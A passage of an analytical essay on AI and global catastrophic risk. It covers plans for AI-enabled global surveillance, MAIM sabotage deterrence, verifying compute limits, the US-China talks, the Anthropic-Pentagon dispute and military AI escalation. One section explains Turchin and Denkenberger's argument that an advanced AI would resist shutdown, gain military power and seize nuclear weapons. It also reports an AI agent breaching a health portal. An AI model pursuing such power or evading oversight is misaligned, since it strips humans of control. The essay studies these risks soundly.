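The first stage of Turchin's plan requires a decisive lead, but he concedes that most of the leads he describes are only major, and that a smaller lead would make a takeover riskier and possibly more violent. He proposes to get a decisive lead by combining several types of narrow AI in a project so large that only the United States or China could pay for it, but he doesn't show that the combination would be enough.

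Sotala does give Turchin some support on another point. Turchin says a decisive advantage in Sotala's sense requires superintelligence, but Sotala thinks an AI might need only the abilities that a takeover depends on, and could be worse than people at everything else. A state with a few very strong tools might then get closer to such an advantage than Turchin's summary of Sotala suggests.

### Whether a lead could be used for policing

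Turchin himself raises most of the practical objections, and two of them concern time. He expects any decisive advantage to last at most a year. Bostrom estimates that a surveillance system like his Panopticon would take many years to build, not counting the years needed to win political support. An agency that began building when it gained its lead would therefore lose the lead long before it could police anything. It could build the system beforehand, but it would have to install equipment in foreign laboratories before it had the power to insist on it.

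The American nuclear monopoly after 1945 offers a partial comparison. Many of the scientists who built the bomb wanted to place nuclear energy under international control, but as Bostrom recounts, they had little influence by then, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Spies helped the Soviet project, but it would have succeeded within another year or two without them. The American lead lasted about four times as long as the one Turchin expects, and it ended without global control of the technology. The United States didn't go to war to stop the Soviet project, so nobody knows whether force would have worked. Still, a government with an intelligence lead might use it for something other than policing dangerous technology, or lose it to espionage.

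An agency could also overestimate its lead. Turchin warns that a failed takeover could cause a world war, one of the catastrophes the plan is meant to prevent. His method for avoiding this mistake depends on seeing everything a rival has, but a rival will hide its best work most carefully. The Enigma example is less reassuring than he suggests, because a government that discovers a spy in its network can keep behaving normally and send false information through the network. Its failure to react therefore doesn't prove that it is behind.

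Rivals could also start the war themselves. In 2019, Turchin and two colleagues considered an AI meant to stop every other country from building one. They argued that other states might respond with a preemptive nuclear strike, and that the mere intention to build such a system would attract foreign secret services. The same reasoning applies to an intelligence agency with narrow tools, because a rival cares more about losing its independence than about the type of software. Some strategists expect states to deter such projects by threatening sabotage. Sotala describes two AI systems that could each win if they prepared for longer, but have a reason to act early in case the other moves first. Two governments in a close contest would face the same pressure.

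Turchin admits that some kinds of narrow AI could give a state its advantage but be useless for policing. A program that excels at planning against one opponent, for example, could not detect a small team training a dangerous model in a rented data centre. He writes that people would then have to invent additional solutions quickly. They would have less than a year, in a world that had just been through a takeover.

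The 2019 paper describes a less violent route, in which most countries join a common system peacefully and use force only against the few that refuse. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green doubt this could happen under current conditions, but think a visible disaster, such as an AI-based computer virus that wrecked infrastructure, might change governments' minds. This route would avoid a world war, but it would not depend on one agency's lead.

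### Motives and abuse

A government that could dominate the world might not want to use its power against catastrophic risks. Turchin thinks nationalist or sectarian goals are a more likely motive for a takeover. He still expects the winner to control other people's AI projects, because the takeover would have shown how powerful AI can be. But a winner with such goals would have little reason to restrict its own projects, so the most advanced laboratory might be the only one that nobody inspected. Turchin also warns that corrupt officials could capture the system for private profit, and that people who want quick gains make poor long-term decisions.

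Ordinary surveillance states give some idea of what could follow. Turchin notes that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, used information to dominate citizens before computers were common. A worldwide version would be harder to escape or overthrow. Bostrom points out that if a world government adopted a harmful ideology, it might never allow experiments that could show people a better way to live. Turchin adds that violent resistance to such a government could become a new catastrophic risk.

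Bostrom suggests building the surveillance system in advance and leaving most of it switched off until an emergency. In the worst case, people might have only hours or days between learning of a new danger and needing protection from it, which would be too little time to build the system. He accepts that this means "developing a system for turnkey totalitarianism". He quotes the objection that officials might use home cameras only with a warrant for many years, until someone less scrupulous took over.

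Bostrom's main safeguard is "structured transparency". Several independent bodies would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. Software could hide faces and names until an investigator had grounds to see them. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. This is plausible, since governments tend to expand surveillance after attacks. But he leaves open whether the safeguards could work in practice.

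Another difficulty is that many people would reject a ban on AI research. Bostrom argues for a power to prevent acts that more than 99% of people strongly oppose, such as destroying a city. AI research doesn't come close to meeting that test, since it is legal and profitable, and governments pay for much of it. Turchin's AI Police would therefore have to use more force and would create more opponents.

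Bostrom suggests that anyone who wants to act now might start with narrower measures in the areas where a black ball seems most likely. For example, a small number of closely monitored companies could make synthetic DNA for everyone, and laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff who do the riskiest work. He warns that such measures would protect people only in some scenarios, and perhaps only for a time. But they would be far less intrusive, and no state would have to conquer another to introduce them.

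### The premise that narrow AI leads

Turchin's plan relies on a forecast that "Narrow AI is advancing while AGI is lagging." This described 2018 reasonably well, when some of the most impressive systems had mastered board games such as Go. By 2026, general-purpose models had become the main product of the leading AI companies. The Pentagon had given them to its staff through GenAI.mil, and European cyber agencies were using them to find flaws in software. These models are clearly not narrow, though people disagree about how close they are to AGI.

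The change weakens the plan. Turchin wanted a narrow tool because a less capable machine would be easier to control, but an agency today would probably use general-purpose models to read intercepted messages, since they can handle many languages and subjects. The agency would then be using the kind of system it was supposed to restrict. Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection to the original Nanny would apply again, though less strongly while the models remain below superhuman level.

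The lead also appears to have moved to AI companies. Turchin expected a secret agency to take ideas from public research and stay ahead of it, but the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new commercial models suggests it is trying to keep up with the companies. A secret programme might be further ahead, but there is no public evidence of one. Agencies still have data, sensors and legal powers that companies lack, so they could have an advantage in surveillance even without the best model. They would still depend on a supplier, which might object to the work.

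### Anthropic, the Pentagon and who sets the limits

One supplier, Anthropic, did object. It refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons, so Claude is missing from GenAI.mil. In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply-chain risk. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not back down, and the company sued.

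The courts have since reached different results on two related designations. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled against the government. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she found that officials had acted on "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising them, and that they had no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its model.

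On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different rule. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, who found "ample support" for the label. Anthropic had acknowledged building restrictions into Claude, and Katsas thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would alter the model to block work the department considered authorised and necessary. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

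Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed. In her reading, "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" isn't the kind of risk that legally allows a government to blacklist a company. In any surveillance system, a customer can argue with a limit it knows about, but sabotage through a hidden limit could corrupt the results without anyone noticing.

Both sides have claimed support from the courts. Hegseth posted "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk", and the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the ruling "completely validates the Department's position". Anthropic said that it "respectfully disagrees", noted that another federal court had found the parallel designation unlawful, and was considering further review. Judge Lin's decision remained in effect. The September ruling allowed the Pentagon to continue removing Claude from its systems and to forbid contractors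 to use it in defence work, but did not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is useful evidence about the safeguards Bostrom has in mind. Anthropic's restrictions worked a little like one of his independent permissions, because the Pentagon could not use Claude for certain purposes unless the company agreed. The Pentagon responded by removing the company, and it could still get general-purpose models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. The dispute does not prove that the Pentagon planned mass surveillance of Americans. The two sides were arguing about who could rule it out, and the appeals court did not decide whether it would be acceptable.

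A supplier's refusal can therefore delay a surveillance programme or draw public attention to it, but can't reliably stop it while other suppliers are willing to help. Anthropic could at least take its case to court, where judges published their reasons and one of them dissented. Outsiders would have much less opportunity to challenge a secret programme of the kind Turchin describes. The permissions would hold only if the agency needed approval from a court, legislature or foreign government that it had no power to replace.

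## The case for mutual monitoring between rival states

A government can't remove the check that a foreign rival places on its intelligence agency. Some writers therefore want rival states to monitor each other with satellites, spies and AI tools, so that none of them can build something catastrophic in secret. Unlike the plan for one power to police everybody, this doesn't require any state to dominate the others. It would stop working if one state got so far ahead that it no longer had to care what the others saw.

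Mutual monitoring could support either deterrence or a treaty. Under deterrence, each state threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival goes too far. Under a treaty, states agree to limit what they build and monitor each other for violations. Both require the ability to detect a large AI project that its owner may be trying to hide.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The best-known deterrence proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. When it was published, Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a data company that also works for the Pentagon, and he has since become Meta's chief AI officer. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which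 each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, so neither had a reason to start a war.

Suppose country A tries to build a superintelligence before anyone else. If A loses control of the system, every country is in danger. If A keeps control, it may gain a "strategic monopoly", which would leave its rivals at its mercy. Country B loses in both cases, so it has a reason to stop the project before A finishes. B could secretly interfere with the training, launch a cyberattack on the data centre or, in the extreme case, bomb it. Because A expects this, it has less reason to start the project, and the same reasoning would restrain B.

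The paper distinguishes a strategic monopoly from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can overpower its rivals in most ways but still has to fear their nuclear weapons. A cyberweapon that wrecked a country's infrastructure might give its owner subnuclear dominance. A monopoly would require more, such as a way to find every missile submarine or an impenetrable missile defence. The distinction affects when B would sabotage A, because B's nuclear weapons are its main protection against A's revenge, and B would lose that protection if it waited until A had a monopoly.

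Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM mainly as a description. They think that sabotaging an AI project is fairly easy, so the major powers are already in this position whether or not they have chosen it. They recommend several ways to make it more stable:

- Governments should tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular acts, in steps of increasing severity, so that a small act of sabotage doesn't grow into a war.
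- They should build AI data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
- They should let rivals see enough of what happens in the data centres to know whether they have anything to fear.

The threat only works on states, because a terrorist group has no large data centre to lose. The strategy therefore also includes tracking AI chips, protecting models from theft and having AI companies block malicious users. The rivals' interests overlap more here, because neither government wants terrorists to have an AI system that can design a virus.

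Wang has since become more openly worried about losing control. In an essay of 22 November 2026, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control alongside a superintelligence a thousand times smarter and more capable than people. If he is right, A would gain nothing by winning, which is a good reason for A to stop but also gives B a stronger reason to attack if A doesn't.

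### Whether the threat would work

B has to detect the project, decide what to do and carry out the sabotage before A finishes. Suppose A needs 18 months to build a data centre and train its system. B notices after ten months, its government takes three to decide, and its hackers need six to get into the data centre. They are ready after 19 months, a month too late. B can save those six months by breaking into A's computers beforehand. But A might discover the intruders and conclude that an attack has begun.

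Detection may be the hardest of these steps. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) treat MAIM as a prominent example of arms control for military AI, but they argue that arms control isn't ready for AI. Drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, they point out that nuclear weapons need large physical facilities, while AI is digital and can advance in small laboratories and computing clusters. Satellite photos can reveal a new data centre but not the discovery of a much better training method inside it. B might know about the building for years and still miss the moment when the project became dangerous.

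Hendrycks and colleagues would deal with this through espionage and transparency at the data centres. Unlike espionage, transparency needs A's permission. If A lets foreigners check what its chips are doing, the two countries have already gone some way towards a treaty.

It is also unclear what should count as going too far. A missile launch is a single event that both sides can recognise, but AI improves gradually, and a company can train a commercial chatbot on the same chips that a government would use to seek dominance. Computing power is fairly easy to measure, but limiting it would also restrict ordinary products. A limit on what a system can do would match the danger better, but one state can't test a model that its rival hasn't released.

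One possible limit is AI systems carrying out AI research without people, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion". Even this would be hard to recognise from outside, since laboratories hand over research tasks gradually. The paper calls setting thresholds a "wicked" problem, meaning that the requirements are unclear and each attempted solution can create new difficulties. Preparing a cyberattack on a data centre is a "tame" problem by comparison. The limit matters more because the strategy also encourages states to compete in AI, so each would try to get as close to the limit as it safely could.

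Then A has to believe that B would act. In one respect MAIM is more believable than a nuclear threat, because sabotage can be secret and need not kill anybody. But A also has less to fear, because it would lose a project rather than its cities, and it could start again if it had stored copies of its models elsewhere. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010, delayed Iran's nuclear programme but did not end it. Repeated sabotage might keep a project from ever finishing, though A would learn from each attack which weaknesses to repair.

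If B sabotages A's training secretly and A blames a software bug, B has delayed the project but hasn't deterred anyone. If B admits responsibility, A may retaliate. Under MAIM, B also has to strike first on the basis of intelligence that might be wrong, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an attack that has already happened. An agreed series of responses would reduce the risk of war, but A could still treat the bombing of a data centre on its territory as an act of war, whatever B had announced.

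The threat is therefore most convincing against a huge, visible project that takes years to build, and much weaker against a sudden improvement in software that A already runs on ordinary computers.

### National technical means in nuclear arms control

States have monitored each other's weapons before. They can use their own satellites, sensors and interception equipment, known as national technical means, to check whether a rival is keeping an agreement without relying on its word or sending anyone across the border. Fujimoto and Benz mention photoreconnaissance satellites and electronic surveillance as routine examples.

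Cold War treaties made this spying easier. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means, and not to deliberately conceal things in ways that made checking harder. Negotiators also chose limits that the available equipment could check. An agreement signed on the same day restricted missile launchers because a satellite could count silos but not the warheads inside a missile.

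Verifying the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 required satellites and, for some rules, inspectors on the ground. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the two looked identical from the outside but carried different arrangements of warheads. Experts developed a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads, so that inspectors could tell the missiles apart with little disruption to the base.

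Fujimoto and Benz think AI has nothing comparable to the neutron detector, whose readings trained experts can check against an objective standard. No test of an AI system can reliably show the harm it might do later. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, the mathematical structures on which modern AI runs, but their methods don't yet give evidence that experts everywhere would accept. AI also changes so quickly that a treaty could be out of date by the time diplomats finish negotiating it.

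The nuclear system is also in decline. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. Both countries still have their satellites, but they no longer have those limits to check.

### What monitors could see of a large AI project

An AI treaty would need something that monitors can count, and computing power is the most obvious choice. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, reports that South Korean rules and a Chinese framework both single out AI systems trained with a total of roughly 10²⁶ calculations. A draft bill in the US Congress proposes a similar threshold. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, believes that 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ could serve as an international standard if governments review it as algorithms improve.

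Monitors might have only about a month to detect a training run of 10²⁶ operations if they began looking when it started. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that many AI companies have used for training, would finish the run in roughly 29 days, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Monitors would do better to look for the data centre while workers are still building it.

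Satellite and aerial images, including infrared ones, could help to find large data centres, which need a big building, a power supply and cooling equipment. Armed forces already train image classifiers to detect launchers, and could train them to detect cooling equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining the images with inspections of suspicious sites. The images would be less useful if a data centre were built underground. Monitors might see the digging, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that they may not be able to tell a data centre from other underground construction.

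**Power.** The 100,000 chips would draw about 130 megawatts. Monitors could look for demand on that scale in the electricity grid and for generators that aren't connected to it. But a state could hide the supply, because the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much electricity. Chips also become about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year. At that rate, a cluster with the same computing power would need 51 megawatts after two years and less than 8 after six. By then it would be hard to pick out, since a 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at around 500.

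How much this matters depends on what the cheating state wants. If its rivals are building ever larger systems, it has to keep up, and its power demand will probably stay large. A treaty that holds everyone at 10²⁶ operations makes cheating easier, because a hidden project can get ahead by slightly exceeding that limit. The treaty would therefore have to lower its limit over time, or monitors would have to get better at finding small sites.

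Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track the most capable AI chips by following shipments, checking inventories and adding software that reports a chip's location. Following each chip from owner to owner could still work if a developer spread the training over many small sites, which satellite images might miss. Ten clusters of 10,000 H100s would each draw about 13 megawatts and look much like any other data centre, but together they would contain as many chips as a single cluster of 100,000.

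Chip tracking misses chips that never enter the records. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* mentions scrutiny over the alleged smuggling of top-end AI chips. China is also developing its own chips, which an American register wouldn't cover. And a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* explains that Chinese organisations have been able to rent computing power in overseas data centres without buying the restricted processors. The US Commerce Department introduced new restrictions on such rentals in November 2026.

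Data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, so the suppliers' public statements and private records could reveal a site whose owner had bought the chips secretly. But if a country made all these components itself, its government could order the manufacturers to say nothing.

Inspectors could enter a declared data centre and install cameras to check that nobody moved the chips or tampered with the monitoring equipment. They could also compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses both methods at nuclear sites. But inspectors need permission to enter, and they can't visit a site they don't know about. Even inside, they would struggle to tell whether the chips were training a medical model or a weapon without seeing software that its owner wanted to keep secret.

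**Spies, informants and interception.** *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human intelligence, which includes spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international officials, as highly feasible. An engineer who reports a secret project can explain its purpose, which a photograph cannot, and the report is just as useful if the project is spread over twenty sites. Intelligence agencies could also intercept staff messages, but encryption can hide the contents and the rival may plant false messages.

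The time needed to find a hidden project depends on how well these methods work together. Suppose one method has a 10% chance of exposing the project each month. It would have an even chance of success after six or seven months and a 72% chance after a year. Three such methods, if independent, would have an even chance after little more than two months and a 98% chance after a year. But the methods wouldn't be fully independent. For example, a bunker with its own reactor would hide a project from both satellites and monitoring of the electricity grid. The 10% is also only illustrative, and a realistic figure would be hard to obtain because the best-hidden projects never appear in the records.

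Even imperfect monitoring can discourage cheating. A state that wanted to hide a large project would have to avoid well-known suppliers, build underground and trust every member of its staff. These precautions would make the project slower and more expensive, and would give other states more time to respond, which also helps the deterrence version.

### Talks between the United States and China

America and China, the two leading AI powers, have begun to talk about AI risks but haven't agreed to verify anything. In May 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two countries would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. In September he and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led their countries' first AI dialogue as part of trade negotiations.

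At a summit in Washington that ended on 25 September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes the phrase from a White House fact sheet, and Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) gives the Chinese account of both steps. The countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

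The channel is for reporting accidents and doesn't give either country a new way to find out what the other is hiding. The two governments would also need to define an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group says one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. An OpenAI agent has already breached an Australian government health data portal. Both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree which ones to pass on. California, New York and China already have some reporting rules to build on.

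A channel like this would be especially useful if states were also threatening sabotage. If an American agent got into a Chinese data centre by accident, China might think the United States was attacking. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an incident wasn't deliberate. A phone call would help, but the caller might be lying, so the other side would want logs and technical details. These could reveal how the company's systems work. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two countries protect such information.

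Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump said at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". His government had issued the new rules on remote access to advanced chips three days before the meeting, and China objected to them.

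Bessent later told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions". VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this, and TechRadar reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The agreement would be harder to check than a limit on computing power, because a satellite can't show whether an officer considered a strike for an hour or approved a machine's recommendation after two seconds.

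The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the US-China AI dialogue would be on 27 November. Bessent had said earlier that month that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange could help with verification later, because inspectors would need tests that both sides trusted.

Few of the experts reporters interviewed expect a treaty soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, another think tank, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. But he thinks dialogue can help the governments understand the risks and build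 confidence. Fujimoto and Benz see a similar role for confidence-building measures, which the Cold War powers used to reduce risk through openness and cooperation without agreeing to give up any weapons.

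## The case that defence AI adds more risk than it removes

Adapting defence tools, policing the world and mutual monitoring all depend on AI systems that governments can trust in an emergency. Some critics think armed forces are rushing to adopt AI that nobody has properly tested, and that talk of catastrophe is one reason why. Others worry about using AI close to nuclear weapons, or about what a very advanced AI could do with an army's equipment.

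### How safety language can weaken safety

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have used two claims to loosen the standards for military AI: that the United States is in an arms race with China, and that AI might end humanity. A buyer who accepts both claims may see delay as more dangerous than a faulty system, and so take a product that engineers would normally reject. Khlaaf and Myers West call the replacement of established safety methods with vaguer ones "safety revisionism". The articles they cite for the arms-race argument include one by Hendrycks and Schmidt, who also proposed deterrence through threats of sabotage.

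The established methods come partly from nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the first atomic bombs, thought that in a democracy, society should decide how much risk to accept and engineers should work out how much risk a system creates. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accepted in everyday life.

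Engineers express some of these limits as safety integrity levels. At level 1, a protective system may fail one to ten times in every 100 times it is needed. At level 4, the strictest, it may fail one to ten times in every 100,000. Such limits are hard to prove by testing alone. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers would need about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure.

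Governments haven't agreed on comparable limits for AI, so companies have largely chosen their own. Khlaaf and Myers West object that the companies also borrow established safety terms. A safety case, for instance, is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. AI developers have applied the term to broad claims, such as that a model won't cause a large-scale catastrophe, without specifying what counts as a catastrophe or how unlikely it has to be. A military buyer who hears that a model has a safety case may therefore think engineers have tested it far more strictly than they have.

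### Capability evaluations and fitness for purpose

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do in general. Testers might give it puzzles, exam questions or programming tasks, or see whether it will explain how to make a virus. A fitness-for-purpose test checks whether a complete system does one job, in the conditions where people will use it, without causing unacceptable harm. Defence engineers do this through verification, which checks that the system meets its safety specification, and validation, which checks that it does its job in its real setting.

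Suppose an army wants a model to translate intercepted phone calls. A high score on a general language test doesn't show how well the model translates a regional dialect on a bad line, or whether officers notice its mistakes. Testers would need recordings like those the army collects. They would also have to check whether a mistranslation could get through the rest of the process and put an innocent person on a target list. Khlaaf and Myers West write that Israeli forces have used general-purpose models on intercepted communications in Gaza, despite evidence that these models handle Arabic poorly.

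Aviation regulators work in a similar way. They certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no test for vehicles in general.

The looser approach could also make armed forces easier to attack. Commercial and military versions of a model often aren't fully separate, so an enemy who tampers with the public training data may affect both. Jane Rathbun, a US Navy chief information officer, warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use.

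The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, issued nine months after the paper, fits this criticism closely because it puts speed ahead of testing and alignment. There is less evidence that fear of human extinction caused the loosening, since many people with that fear want armed forces to be more careful. For example, Buterin distrusts militaries, and Anthropic lost its place at the Pentagon because it insisted on limits.

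Capability evaluations can also find dangerous abilities that fitness-for-purpose tests miss. If a model can help an amateur make a pandemic virus, the government needs to know, even if the army bought the model only to fill in forms. But a general evaluation does not prove that the model is good enough to help choose targets.

### Paths to nuclear escalation

Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, ask whether military AI could help to cause a global catastrophe. They set the threshold at one million deaths across several regions within a few years. They are most worried about nuclear war, and distinguish four ways in which one could start:

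- **Intentional escalation:** a state believes that AI has given it an advantage and attacks on purpose, for example to destroy its rival's leadership in one strike.
- **Inadvertent escalation:** leaders use nuclear weapons because they have wrong information.
- **Catalytic escalation:** a third party provokes a war between two others, for example by hacking into one side's warning system.
- **Accidental escalation:** human and technical failures combine to cause a launch that nobody properly decided on.

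The most direct danger would come from letting software order a nuclear launch or choose the targets. Late in the Cold War the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system with a few human operators that could launch the country's arsenal almost automatically if sensors detected a nuclear attack and contact with the Kremlin broke off. But Maas and colleagues found little interest in full automation among today's governments, and senior US officials have promised to keep a person involved. Developers may also have too few reliable pictures of targets such as mobile missile launchers to train a model to find them.

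AI can raise the risk even if people make every launch decision. It can speed up a conflict and leave leaders less time to think, and a false belief about a rival's AI can have the same effect. If country A thinks country B's software can locate all of A's missiles within ten minutes, A may plan to launch within nine, whether or not the software works.

Nuclear forces also depend on ordinary systems such as electricity grids and the computers that hold intelligence reports. AI in those systems could fail and leave commanders without electricity or with false information. AI-generated disinformation could confuse leaders in a crisis, and a third party could use it to set two nuclear powers against each other.

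Hackers could use AI against the command systems. A cyberattack on equipment that serves both conventional and nuclear forces might look like preparation for a nuclear strike, even if the attacker only wanted to disrupt a conventional war. In 2023 Maas and colleagues knew of no evidence that states were systematically using AI for cyberattacks. AI agents have since become more capable. If one got into a military network, as an OpenAI agent got into the Australian health portal, it could cause a crisis no government intended.

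Military AI in other areas could also disturb the balance between nuclear powers. For example, new technologies that make it easier to find a rival's nuclear weapons may tempt either side to strike first.

Nobody has measured how likely any of these scenarios is. False alarms during the Cold War show that carefully designed systems can still fail, and Maas and colleagues note that automatic safeguards sometimes add to the danger by making a system harder to understand. Small changes in probability matter because the consequences are so large. The American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the targeted countries. If AI added one chance in 10,000 of a war on that scale, the expected toll would be 28,500 deaths, and a protective programme would be worthwhile only if it were expected to save more lives than that. The same calculation favours AI if AI makes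 war less likely, for instance by exposing a false alarm.

### Whether autonomous weapons could cause a catastrophe

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human operator. Maas and colleagues think these weapons are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe by themselves in the near future, mainly because an attacker would need so many of them.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre supposes that a small armed drone could cost $100. If half the drones succeed and delivery doubles the cost, an attack that causes 100,000 casualties would cost $40 million. On the same assumptions, a million deaths would take two million drones and $400 million. Many governments could afford that, but a 2019 forecast expected buyers worldwide to purchase only about 2,000 military attack drones over the following decade. Civilian factories had more capacity, since consumers bought around five million drones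 in 2020.

The forecast is badly out of date because both sides in Ukraine have used small attack drones in far greater numbers, so the argument about supply is weaker than it was in 2023. An attacker would still have to get the drones past defences and close to millions of people in several regions, and the major powers already have nuclear weapons that can kill more people. Maas and colleagues are less sure about drones that carry biological or chemical weapons, or that a government uses for genocide.

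### Military power as a goal of advanced AI

In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger consider a danger that could arise even if every army used its AI systems responsibly. They build on AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to develop the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and protecting themselves. Turchin and Denkenberger add military power to these intermediate goals.

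Suppose a very advanced AI has the goal of curing every disease on Earth, permanently. Its creators might switch it off, a government might seize its computers, or another team might build an AI with different goals. Any of these would prevent it from finishing the job, so even with a kind purpose, it has a reason to gain power over all three groups. Turchin and Denkenberger define militarisation to include any tool that can kill opponents or change their will without negotiation, so it covers hacking as well as missiles.

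They expect this tendency to merge with national defence. An AI project that works with people in the armed forces would have an early advantage over civilian projects, and a superintelligence developed by such a project would improve itself faster but have distorted values. They also cite the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks an AI would avoid building large forces of its own because people would notice them. It would be more likely to seize existing nuclear weapons or make something small, such as a biological weapon. If armed forces had already connected AI agents to their weapons, as the Pentagon's Agent Network project might, much of the work of seizing those weapons would already be done.

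Giving states better AI might help them resist a hostile AI system, but Turchin and Denkenberger think a smaller gap in power between the two sides could make the fight more violent.

The argument applies to an AI that pursues a goal without limits and can plan far ahead. A chatbot that looks up recruitment rules has a limited task and no obvious reason to seek control of missiles. The risk is more serious with an agent that works for weeks on a command network under broad orders to defeat an enemy. The argument also counts against Turchin's own AI Police, because that system would have worldwide surveillance and instructions to stop every rival project.

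### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) is the fullest account of the Pentagon's investigation. It relies on unnamed officials who took part in the investigation. Many other articles repeat the same officials' statements, so they don't independently confirm the account.

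The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017 it had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls. An intelligence analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that this database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

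The site went into Maven along with other possible targets and came out as a recommendation for the first day. According to the investigators, Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to warn them about outdated or inconsistent information. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

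The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and nobody from these teams reviewed the school site. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not required.

The competing account is that people made the mistake and AI might have caught it. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti (2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*) that the compound had probably been on a list that analysts had built up over decades. The analysts missed changes in the satellite pictures, and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Software that compares old and new images, or even an internet search, could have revealed the error.

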